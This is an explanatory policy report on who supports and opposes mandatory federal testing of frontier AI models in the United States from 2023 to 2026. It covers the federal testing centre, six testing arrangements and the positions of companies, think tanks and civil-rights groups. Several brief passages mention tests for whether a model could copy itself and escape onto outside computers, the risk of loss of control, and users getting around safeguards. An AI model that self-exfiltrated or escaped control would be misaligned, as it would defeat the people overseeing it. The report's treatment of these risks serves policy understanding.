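# Who supports and who opposes mandatory federal AI testing in the United States, 2023–2026

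## What mandatory federal AI testing would require, and who argues about it

Mandatory federal AI testing would require the most capable AI models to be evaluated for dangerous capabilities by the United States government or an outside body it approves. Members of Congress have proposed versions since 2023, but none has become law. The requirement would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time (frontier models). These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several favoured licensing in 2023 but opposed binding rules by 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory testing.

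Bills usually identify a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Nearly every startup falls below these thresholds. The concern is catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. Present harms, such as discrimination by software that screens job or loan applicants, require different tests on different systems.

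### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can cause damage on that scale or help a person cause it. For example, suppose evaluators test the hacking ability of Heron, an imaginary model that its developer plans to release on 1 May. They build a copy of a small company's network, isolated from the internet and with the kinds of weaknesses real networks have, and put a marked file on the best-protected machine. They give Heron a command line, tell it to fetch the file, and offer no further help. They run the exercise twenty times, recording how often Heron reaches the file and how far it gets when it fails. In this example, it succeeds in six runs.

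Evaluators often run such a test with the safeguards off, because a model that can hack may look incapable if it refuses hacking requests. CAISI, the federal testing centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing again with the safeguards on shows how much of the model's hacking ability an ordinary user could use.

The score still needs interpreting. A run may fail only because the evaluators gave the model poor tools, or succeed by exploiting a shortcut that no real network would offer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake in the steps leading to it (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). A score of six out of twenty also doesn't settle whether Heron should go on sale. Someone has to decide what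 score is too high, and with which safeguards in place.

Some AI risks have no accepted test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 proposals line by line. She found no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In her view, even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed testing methods. If Congress required all of these tests, evaluators would need years to work out how to run some of them.

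### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills and company proposals of mid-2026 use the earlier name, CAISI.

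NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* relies on developers' consent. It lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. No statute establishes it, so an administration can reshape it without a vote in Congress.

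### Six arrangements, from voluntary testing to licensing

Proposals for testing differ mainly in what may happen after the test. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | What the law compels |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Government, by agreement | Nothing |
| Published self-tests | The developer | Testing and publication |
| Third-party audits | A private outside body | Submission to the audit |
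| Compulsory government evaluation without a veto | Government | Submission before release |
| Evaluation with a power to block | Government or an approved evaluator | Submission, and obedience to an order to stop |
| Licensing | A public authority | No release (or no training) without permission |

Under voluntary testing, Heron's developer has agreed to give CAISI access in April. CAISI reports the six successes. The developer can add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead on 1 May, and nobody else can delay it. The test results still give the government time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

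A law requiring developers to publish their own tests does not change who makes that decision. The developer must test Heron itself, publish the results and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A regulator can fine it for publishing nothing or for lying, but not for releasing a risky model. Khan objects that the developer also decides what to redact as a trade secret or a security matter, categories she considers broad enough to hide almost anything.

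Third-party audits can check two different things. One is whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework still gets a clean report. OpenAI's blueprint asks for a yearly audit largely of this kind. The other is whether the framework and the risk assessment are adequate. Anthropic wants an evaluator to have access to the models and the unredacted risk report, and to publish any disagreement with the company's estimate of the danger. Neither check delays Heron unless the statute makes a good result a condition of release, and a periodic audit may well come months after 1 May. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have required audits twice a year by licensed private organisations. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, distinguished this from pre-market review because no agency would gain a veto. Hardly any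 auditors exist, and the developer would pay them. Khan suggests the government could do the job itself, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

OpenAI's blueprint centres on compulsory government evaluation without a veto. Heron's developer would have to submit the model to CAISI before release, and CAISI could delay the release until it finished its evaluation or a statutory deadline passed, whichever came first. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer could decline them and release Heron anyway if it published the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of staff or time, the developer could release Heron unevaluated without penalty. Khan considers the lack of any power to stop a release the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks, because publishing a warning does not prevent the release and liability comes only after the damage. She also objects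 to the deadline because it makes the testing requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest, and she suggests either funding that matches the workload or a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She grants that the absence of a veto keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Her criticism of the deadline seems right whatever one thinks of the veto, because a test that lapses for lack of staff protects nobody, and CAISI's present budget makes such lapses likely.

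A power to block changes who has the last word. Among the options in Anthropic's framework is an agency that could seek to halt further releases, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use, on any of four grounds:

- the developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
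- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards on.

In one version, the agency would have to sue to delay Heron's release, and a judge would decide. If the agency did nothing, Heron would be released on 1 May.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have 30 days to review them and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the developer submitted Heron on 1 April, it might have to wait until the end of May. If the government had not responded by then, it would be treated as having consented.

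Under licensing, the developer may not release Heron, or in stricter versions even train it, until a public authority grants permission, so the authority can delay it simply by not answering. The developer also has to show that Heron is safe enough, whereas an agency with a power to block has to show grounds for stopping it. American aviation works like licensing, with regulators certifying an aircraft design before it enters commercial service. Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator sets standards, runs crash tests and can order recalls. People on both sides of the AI debate often use these comparisons, but they describe different arrangements.

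### The participants and their money

Most of the arguments come from six groups. Frontier developers, to whom the mandate would directly apply, fund their policy work from sales and investors' capital. Trade associations such as TechNet and BSA get most of their money from members' dues and speak for companies that may disagree with one another. The most active investor is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that earns fees and a share of profits from the funds it manages. It claims to speak for "Little Tech", its name for startups and small developers.

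National-security think tanks, such as the Center for a New American Security, draw on government contracts, foundation grants and corporate gifts, some from technology companies. Safety advocates, such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode, focus on catastrophic risk and depend mostly on philanthropy, much of it from fortunes made in technology. Civil-rights groups, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, prioritize present harms and rely on foundations and individual donors. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A group's funding may help explain its view, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

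### How to tell what a group wants

Congressional testimony is public, and committee members can press witnesses, but witnesses tend to talk about principles. Comments filed with an agency are usually more exact because the agency has asked particular questions and lawyers have edited the answers. An endorsement of a specific text reveals the most about what arrangement a group will accept, as long as the text doesn't change. Lobbying reports, which federal law requires every quarter, list the issues and bills a lobbyist worked on and the money involved, but not whether the client supported or opposed them. Campaign money shows what a donor is willing to pay for. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, must disclose their donors, but some of those donors are nonprofits that need not name their own, and the advertisements may never mention AI.

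A company's actions can also leave its position on mandatory testing unclear. A developer that signs a testing agreement with CAISI may see it as a first step towards a mandate or as a reason not to have one.

It is therefore hard to know what someone who supports "regulation" wants until they name the arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for mandatory testing in June 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, Heron's developer could read CAISI's warning, publish it and release the model the same day, but a court could forbid the release under the stronger options in Anthropic's plan.

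### Preemption and the law in December 2026

Supporters also differ on what should happen to state law. Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The federal law can set a floor, which leaves stricter state rules standing, or a ceiling, which cancels them. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who is drafting his own testing bill, accepts a floor but would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI supports preempting state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in the company's own framework, and only for the functions that Congress expressly takes over. Khan points out that timing matters as much as scope. Congress can displace state law on the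 day a bill takes effect, while CAISI's tests may be years away, so a company might support such a bill for the preemption alone.

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing. Federal testing rests on CAISI's agreements and a June 2026 executive order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described as voluntary in form. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. States have gone further. California's SB 53 is in force, New York has enacted the RAISE Act, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. These measures cover transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the Illinois bill adds third-party audits, but none sets up government testing before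 release. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act was still under revision on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to push for frontier-safety legislation, though its scope and timing are uncertain under a Republican president.

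Although the federal testing framework is voluntary, the government has restricted access to released models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it, under export-control rules, to cut off every foreign national from two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the company complied by disabling both for all customers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode turned the voluntary framework into de facto licensing. That overstates the case if licensing means that every developer must get permission first. But the government did get two models off the market, using a power that Congress had not written for AI testing and without a published standard that the developer could have met beforehand.

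## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI

At Congress's first hearing on rules for frontier AI, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, which is the strictest of these arrangements. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records Senator Dick Durbin saying he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

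### What Altman asked for

Altman supported licensing more firmly in person than in his written testimony. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for AI models above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. Registration alone would require a developer to tell the government about a model, but not to wait for approval. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked him in person whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman said yes, and he agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away.

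He gave the details when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. A new agency would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the license of any developer that broke the safety standards. Each model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would then audit the results against public thresholds, which is stricter than checking whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

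Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computation used in training, though the threshold would have to change over time, falling as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Startups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

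Altman narrowed the proposal considerably in an exchange with Senator Mazie Hirono. He told her that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most tasks, rather than for what models could do at the time. He did not know how far off such systems were. Under that version of the scheme, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, its best model, without a licence. A rule against dangers that have not yet appeared should leave present products alone, but this also meant that Altman was offering to accept a constraint on future models at little immediate cost to his company.

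### Marcus's safety review and IBM's objection

Marcus wanted a review that would have applied to products already on sale. He proposed a check like the Food and Drug Administration's before any widespread release, in which the developer would present outside scientists with a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. Under his proposal, a company could release a system to a million or even ten million people and learn from the results, but somebody independent should examine it before it reached 100 million. He also wanted a Cabinet-level agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them.

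The two thresholds would cover different systems. A model that can help design a pathogen would need Altman's licence even if it had only a few hundred customers. A chatbot with modest abilities might not need that licence, but it would need Marcus's review if it had a vast audience. Marcus's main examples that morning were false medical advice, defamation and political manipulation, where harm grows with the number of users. Altman's threshold is better suited to catastrophic risk, because one capable user could cause a catastrophe.

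Montgomery argued for regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach IBM called precision regulation. Congress would define high-risk uses and set the strictest rules for them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's effects, including its performance on bias tests, and attest that they had done so. She pointed out that an employer or lender who discriminates by relying on an AI tool is already legally responsible. She argued that regulators already had authority over such conduct, and that waiting for a new agency could delay action against present harms.

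When Graham asked her about a new agency and licences, she said she did not think the country needed the agency, but on licences she answered "some of them, potentially, yes." Her opposition softened as the morning went on. She agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and some of the powers they needed, and when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised monitoring agency, she said "absolutely".

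Hirono raised the main difficulty with IBM's approach. The same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a list of permitted uses leaves largely open how to regulate the tool itself. Rules on use work well when a regulator can inspect the user, as with a bank or a hospital, but they work badly against criminals, who will not carry out a required impact assessment. When a criminal is trying to make a weapon, a preventive rule can apply only to the developer.

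### Microsoft's blueprint and Google's reply

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) combined the two approaches nine days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed different rules for three layers of the technology. For applications, such as software that screens mortgage applicants, it thought existing law was mostly sufficient if agencies hired people who understood AI. Powerful general-purpose models would have to meet safety and security requirements before release and would then need a licence for deployment. Data centre operators would need a licence to train or run such models, with conditions on security and export controls. A new agency would administer the rules for models and data centres. MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI* reported that Microsoft specifically endorsed Altman's recommendation, and Fortune's *Microsoft president says the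 U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that the company wanted licences for both models and data centres.

Microsoft argued for treating models separately because, as developers scaled them up, some abilities had appeared that nobody had predicted and that smaller versions lacked. A regulator that examined only finished applications would therefore start too late and have too many products to cover. In the blueprint, Microsoft also promised to share its knowledge to help governments set the threshold, help define the licence requirements, and support enforcement. Governments needed such help in 2023, but the offer would also have given a company seeking licences a part in writing the conditions for them.

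Google disagreed with OpenAI about the agency. In April 2023 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and it received more than 1,400 by 12 June. Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* found that the leading developers agreed regulation was important but disagreed about who should do it. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's comment in favour of a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as NIST would advise the regulators of each sector. Those regulators would oversee AI in their own fields, because banks and hospitals raise different problems and their regulators know those problems best.

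Google and Microsoft held similar views on regulating AI applications. Microsoft's blueprint approvingly cited a Google paper urging governments to direct sector regulators to update their rules for AI. The companies disagreed about how to regulate the models themselves. Google's hub would have expertise and the spokes would have legal authority, but until a model is used in a regulated industry, no spoke obviously has authority over it, even if it could help make a biological weapon. NIST could have written a test for that danger, but it had no power to make developers take it.

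Free-market writers welcomed Google's position for broader reasons. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* called OpenAI and Microsoft's scheme ill-advised, centralised and top-down. The R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* made the same argument and recounted the think tank's comment to the Commerce Department, in which it argued that regulators dwelt on worst cases and were treating new AI tools as guilty until proven innocent, with costly certification before anyone could sell them. Licensing would indeed put the burden of proof on developers, as Marcus wanted. The dispute is over how bad and how likely the worst case is, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence about models more capable than GPT-4.

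### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

At the May hearing Hawley had been sceptical of a new agency. He said agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they supervise, and asked why Congress shouldn't let injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, such as mass misinformation with no single identifiable falsehood to sue over. Hawley countered that the threat of a very large judgment changes behaviour long before a verdict. His argument holds for a solvent company facing harms it can foresee, but less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay.

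In September 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for legislation that included both licensing and legal liability. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to test its models before deployment, manage risks, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. The framework also called for holding companies liable when their models caused harm, including through private lawsuits.

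Naming GPT-4 made the framework much broader than the scheme Altman had described to Hirono, but Microsoft still supported it. Smith, the company's vice chair and president, testified on 12 September that Microsoft backed a licensing regime under an independent body and considered the framework a sensible balance (Smith, 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). He said many important details remained to be worked out. He also repeated the May blueprint's proposal for "safety brakes" to shut off AI systems that control power grids or traffic, and said such systems should run only in licensed data centres.

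Smith's testimony is stronger evidence of Microsoft's position than a general call for regulation, because he was responding to a specific proposal that included a licensing body. But the senators' proposal was a short statement of principles. It did not specify what score on which test would make a developer lose its licence, or how long the body could take to decide. Those provisions determine how much of a burden a licence is to a company, and Microsoft had not yet had to accept or refuse them.

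### The reasoning of "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* made the fullest case for rules on models. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, wrote the paper with more than twenty co-authors, including contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities sufficient to pose a severe threat to public safety.

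"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that frontier models pose three problems. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, even by the developer. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, because users find ways around the safeguards. Models also spread through open publication, theft or imitation by other developers, so a dangerous ability does not stay with the company that first produced it. If all three hold, a government that waits for harm may be unable to withdraw the model that caused it, so it has to regulate the developer before harm occurs.

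The co-authors therefore argued for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and a way to ensure compliance. Their initial standards included a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny of the model, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. For compliance, they considered voluntary certification, which they thought unlikely to be enough, an authority with power to punish violations, and a licence requirement for deployment and possibly for development.

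The paper presented licensing as an option for the highest-risk activities, where weaker measures seemed inadequate, and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified. It did not recommend that Congress create a licensing agency at once. Its position was also not necessarily that of the companies that employed some of its authors.

The argument from spread seems strongest to me, because once a model has spread, penalties may come too late. The argument from unexpected abilities supports testing, but a licensing authority can overlook a dangerous ability just as a developer can, and may approve the model in good faith. The co-authors proposed monitoring after release to address this, which works only while somebody can still change or withdraw the model.

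### Would licences protect the companies that asked for them?

Critics suspected that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licensing because it would keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Marcus explained at the May hearing how this could happen with AI. A large company can absorb the costs of a licence and a small one cannot, so a demanding process may shut out new rivals while doing little about safety. Blumenthal, who favoured new rules, shared the concern and warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

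Altman replied by pointing to the threshold. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that it would be a mistake to impose a burden his company could carry but a smaller one could not. He also argued that few companies could train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required, and that a small number would be easier to monitor.

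This answers the complaint on behalf of a startup that builds a product on someone else's model. It does less for a company that hopes to train a frontier model of its own, which would meet the licensing process just as it became a serious competitor. And Altman had said himself that the computing threshold might fall, so an exemption in one year was no promise for the next. (Andreessen Horowitz later built much of its case against federal rules on these costs to startups.)

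A threshold also does not address the other half of Marcus's warning, that the rules might be too weak and give only the appearance of control. An agency that relies on the leading developers to define its tests could end up with tests that those developers' models already pass. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework addressed part of this problem, and the independent scientists Marcus proposed would have helped with the rest. Both remedies would do little without a budget, which the framework did not supply. The companies did have a commercial interest in licensing, but that matters more for deciding who should write the standards than for deciding whether dangerous models need them.

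### The objection from open release

Licensing posed a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta released Llama 2 in this form in July 2023. A licensing authority can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but revoking a licence would have no effect on copies that others have already downloaded. Microsoft's blueprint would also have confined licensed models to licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. A developer could hardly meet that condition while letting the public run the model anywhere.

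Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leading companies of using safety concerns to seek regulatory capture, and told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. At the end of that month, he, Andrew Ng and other researchers signed an open letter organised by Mozilla. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that closed models do too, that public access and scrutiny tend to make technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They asked governments to support independent research and lower barriers for new developers.

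Supporters of licensing had two answers. Altman would have left open-source work below his threshold largely alone. If, as he said, even GPT-4 did not need a licence, neither did the open models available in 2023. For models above the threshold, Anderljung and his co-authors argued that open release was itself part of the danger because it could not be reversed. Outside researchers can find a flaw in an open model and publish a fix, but nobody can make a malicious user install it. The Mozilla letter is persuasive about the value of outside scrutiny, but much less persuasive about a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. The two camps actually disagreed about whether any open model would soon be able to give such help.

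### Which companies endorsed licensing

Later accusations that "the industry" abandoned its support for licensing run together companies that had taken different positions.

| Company | Position in 2023 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed licences above a capability threshold and a new agency | Altman's May testimony |
| Microsoft | Endorsed licences for models and data centres and a new agency | May blueprint; Smith's September testimony |
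| IBM | Preferred rules on uses; allowed that some tools might need licences | Montgomery's May testimony |
| Google | Opposed a single AI regulator; preferred sector regulators | June comment to the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic | Wanted compulsory safety tests before release, without calling for a licence | Dario Amodei's July testimony |
| Meta | Did not endorse licences; defended open release | Llama 2 release; LeCun's public statements |

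Anthropic's position is the hardest to classify. Amodei, its chief executive, told the same subcommittee on 25 July that new models should have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release. The requirement would be close to a licence in practice if a public authority judged the results. But he presented it as a testing and auditing regime, and a statute could also have assigned the tests to private auditors.

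Google and Meta joined OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic in the voluntary commitments the White House announced in July 2023. Smith summarised these as promises to test frontier models for safety risks before release, share information about dangers and invest in security. A company could sign them while opposing any law that made them compulsory, so signing is not evidence of support for licensing.

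The charge of reversal is therefore strongest against OpenAI. Its chief executive asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, then argued against government approval before release when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. His 2023 proposal, however, was for models more capable than any then on sale. Google and Meta may have been wrong to resist licensing, but they had not previously endorsed it.

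## Civil-rights groups and the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap

On 13 September 2023, the day after Microsoft's Brad Smith endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a separate effort to prepare AI legislation. He and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held the first of nine AI Insight Forums, private meetings between senators and invited experts. The attendees included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights organisations. The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap", and a group of civil-society organisations replied five days later with a "Shadow Report".

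The dispute bears on mandatory testing because some critics of the roadmap also believe that talk of AI catastrophes draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Emily Bender, a linguist who signed the Shadow Report, argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023 with the sociologist Alex Hanna. If they are right, a testing law aimed at catastrophic risk might hurt people who face discrimination more than it helps them.

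### The Insight Forums

Schumer considered ordinary committee hearings inadequate for AI, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). More than 150 experts took part in the closed-door forums between September and December. On the eve of the first forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress in private. According to the later Shadow Report, 41 percent of participants had ties to the technology industry.

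The fourth forum dealt with AI in housing, lending, health care and criminal justice. Some participants wanted developers to test such systems for effects on civil rights before anyone used them. The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with catastrophic risk. Schumer began by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, gave a double-digit figure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

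Participants in that forum also argued about priorities. Okezue Bell, president of the civil-society group Fidutam, said discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers if nobody dealt with them. Several others said that work on short-term problems would build the institutions needed for long-term ones.

Two senators besides the hosts attended at least part of the session on catastrophic risk. Five attended the forum on national security the same day. Only two of that forum's 21 participants represented civil-society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center.

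### What the roadmap offered

In *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and innovation. They named bills they wanted passed, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data.

The working group was much less specific about testing. It encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. A year after Altman had told another group of senators which tests he would accept, the working group also asked Senate committees to work out what circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation of AI models".

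In the roadmap, the senators wrote that existing civil-rights law must apply to AI, that regulators must be able to get the information they need to enforce it, and that high-risk uses might call for testing in particular cases. They also backed part of a bill on gaps in financial regulation. But they didn't endorse a general ban on algorithmic discrimination, and in their main sentence on the subject they acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". In law, a rule or tool has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it.

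*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects responses to the roadmap. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called it a treadmill, with much effort and little forward movement. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the Senate's AI forums a stalling tactic.

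Schumer answered that he had never meant the roadmap to be legislation. Lawfare reported that he wanted it to inform the committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of 2024. Congress passed no testing requirement that year, either for catastrophic risk or discrimination. This outcome fits AI Now's account, but it doesn't show that Schumer intended the delay. Congress had also failed for years to legislate on data privacy, where there were no forums to delay it.

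### The Shadow Report

Thirteen organisations contributed to the Shadow Report, whose full title is *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Accountable Tech, AI Now and others, 2024). They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Color Of Change, the Open Markets Institute and Friends of the Earth. Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Demand Progress and others signed it, as did academics such as Bender and the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout. EPIC's announcement (2024) counted itself and 52 other organisations and advocates as supporters.

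The contributors blamed industry influence for the roadmap's omissions. They pointed out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent $64 million on federal lobbying the previous year. That total covers lobbying on all issues, not only AI. The contributors also said the forums had left out whole subjects, including the concentration of power in a few companies and the effects of AI on poor, disabled and immigrant communities.

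The contributors overstated one of these complaints when they wrote that the forum on high-impact uses had included no critics of law-enforcement technology. Surya Mattu attended that forum, and the Shadow Report's list of evidence includes "Machine Bias", an investigation he co-wrote into software that predicts who will commit crimes. The complaint that the senators heard such critics and then ignored them has more support, since the roadmap contains almost nothing about policing.

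Instead of drafting a bill, the contributors set out eleven areas for legislation, with links to 206 publications as evidence:

- racial justice, immigration and poverty;
- labour, consumer protection and privacy;
- competition and industrial policy;
- democracy and climate change;
- accountability for AI systems.

The accountability chapter comes closest to a testing requirement. It calls for checks before deployment and continuing checks afterwards, with the burden on vendors and public authorities to show that a system is beneficial. The contributors wanted evaluators to study social effects as well as technical performance. An evaluator who looked only at performance could confirm that a face-recognition system meets its accuracy target without asking whether police should use it on a protest. The contributors also wanted workers and affected communities to be able to reject a system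 or demand changes.

The Leadership Conference, the Legal Defense Fund, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Public Citizen shared much of the criticism but are not listed as contributors to the Shadow Report or as signatories. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because the Shadow Report cites work by the Leadership Conference. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, supported many of the Shadow Report's goals but called the roadmap an important step forward. The groups' statements from May 2024 show the differences more clearly.

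| Group | View of the roadmap | What it asked for | On the Shadow Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership Conference | A "first small step" that put innovation above real harms | Civil-rights protections in every AI bill | No |
| Lawyers' Committee | Little movement on civil rights | A ban on algorithmic discrimination; bias tests before and after deployment | No |
| ACLU | "The wrong path" | Audits, notice to those affected, and withdrawal of systems nobody can fix | No |
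| Public Citizen | Left the real decisions to committees | Limits on AI companies, covering bias, deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons | No |
| EPIC | A plan for developing AI, with little regulation | Policies for documented harms | Yes |
| AI Now | The product of a stalling tactic | Proof of safety before release; fair competition | Yes |

The groups disagree most sharply over whether testing can make these systems acceptable. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU would allow a hiring program that passes a proper audit. The Shadow Report's chapter on racial justice states that "we cannot reform AI" and calls for breaking up the largest technology companies, while its chapter on immigration calls for suspending AI in policing and enforcement until safeguards exist. Someone who believes AI cannot be reformed may support testing to expose bad systems, but will not accept a good result as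 permission to use a system.

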